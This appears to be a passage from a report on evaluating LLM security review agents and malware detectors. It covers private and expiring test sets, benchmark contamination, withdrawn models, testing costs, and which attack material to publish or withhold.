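Airbnb built a private test set from vulnerabilities it had already fixed. In *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026) used the fact that a confirmed flaw must be present just before its fix and absent just after. Agents reviewed either one of 40 pull requests that had introduced a flaw or one of 49 versions of the codebase that still contained one. GPT-5.5 found the most flaws in the pull requests (52.5%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the most in the codebase (71.4%), but neither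 model's lead over the other was statistically significant.

A tool can overfit even to a private test set. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri had another model revise the agents' prompts based on the missed cases, but stopped after one round because they had no separate cases on which to detect overfitting. A company that uses results from a private set to improve its tool needs a second private set that the developers never see.

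*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) lists several protections, including encrypting the test data, publishing samples without their answers, and adding *canary strings*, unique pieces of text that can later reveal whether a model trained on the data. Another protection is to keep replacing the samples. According to *Position* (2026), LiveBench, a general benchmark, replaces about a sixth of its questions each month, so replacing the whole set takes about six months. An evaluator of LLM analysers could similarly replace private samples with new ones and move the old ones into the public set if they are safe to release.

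### Why test sets expire

Samples from after one model's training cut-off may fall before the next model's. In the date-ordered test set that Szolnoki and Antal built, the share of functions linked to flaws published before the cut-off is zero for the oldest models, 12% for GPT-4o and 59% for Claude Sonnet 4. Far fewer of the functions can therefore serve as unseen samples for Claude Sonnet 4 than for the older models. The 2026 malware that Saul and colleagues collected was new to a model with a January 2025 cut-off, but may not be new to one trained at the end of 2026.

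Suppose the company in the example later buys version 3, whose training data runs to September. Version 3 may have learned from the June files or from reports about them, so a higher June score would be weak evidence of progress. It would be fairer to compare versions 2 and 3 on files that first appeared after September. The June files would still be useful for regression testing, because missing a file the model may already have seen is a clear warning.

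A sample's expiry date is often uncertain. *Benchmark Contamination* notes that further training and access to outside documents both make a model's cut-off less clear, and that it is often accurate to record the cut-off as "unknown". The tester should therefore record when each sample first became public and when its label or explanation did. If the tool can search the web, a sample may expire on the day someone publishes the answer.

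### When a model disappears

A company can compare versions 2 and 3 only while both still run, and it is safest to test both then, on new samples and with fresh attacks. If the company waits until the old model is withdrawn to test its replacement, the scores will come from different samples, and it won't be able to tell whether the update or drift changed them.

Another host may still offer a model that its developer has withdrawn. Abraham and Bucknall report that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, while Amazon's cloud service listed it until September. But the other host's copy may behave differently. For example, Microsoft's Azure service adds a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service does not apply to the same GPT-5 models. Before relying on a substitute, the tester should compare its outputs with saved outputs from the original.

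A downloaded model avoids this problem if the tester keeps the exact model files and the software that runs them. It can also serve as a fixed reference for commercial tools. If its recall also falls by eight points from the January samples to the June samples, it becomes more likely that the commercial tool declined because the samples got harder.

### Cost and scarce harmless files

Running the model is often affordable. De Moura and colleagues collected 95,200 programs from eight commercial models on a $600 budget, partly by using discounted batch processing. Longer inputs and repeated attacks cost more, but preparing data can be a larger obstacle. Pendlebury and colleagues estimated that extracting one detector's features from the entire AndroZoo collection would take almost three years on their three servers. The Airbnb test was limited to 40 cases because the pull request that introduced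 each flaw had to be confirmed by hand.

A company can therefore run regression tests often and save the full adaptive test for larger changes. Going a long time without the adaptive test would be risky, because only that test exposed the main weakness in the example.

Saul and colleagues found that recent harmless files are hard to obtain. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) tracks recall over nine months of malware, but its harmless files have no dates, so it cannot show whether false alarms increased over the same period. False alarms are also hard to measure in vulnerability tests. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri did not measure them, because a finding that matched no known flaw might still be correct. They suggest that measuring precision would require labelled findings on code with no known vulnerabilities. A company can collect harmless files from its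 own systems, but it may be unable to share them, and its false alarm rate may not apply elsewhere.

### What to publish and what to withhold

Other researchers can best check an attack result if they have the samples, the attacks and the tool. But releasing all three could give criminals working malware and a tested way to get it past a product in use. The attacks would also stop being a useful test, because developers could tune their tools to block them.

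A report can withhold the working attacks and still give the exact system tested, the dates, the threat model, the number of attempts, the cost and the full results, including failures and refusals. For public malware, it can list file hashes, which identify each file without supplying it. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri published their method and results, but not Airbnb's vulnerabilities.

If testers withhold the attacks, readers cannot tell whether an apparent success came from a broken sample or a scoring error, and another team cannot repeat the attack on the next version. Testers can reduce this problem by giving the full material to the tool's developer and to a trusted outside group that reruns the test. Abraham and Bucknall similarly suggest giving qualified outsiders access to private test prompts for checks on model providers.

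Contracts may also hinder repeat testing. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine providers and found that six have terms that restrict benchmarking or could discourage it by limiting competitive use. They propose legal protection for good-faith testing in the public interest. Until such protection exists, an outside group may need a provider's permission to repeat the test.
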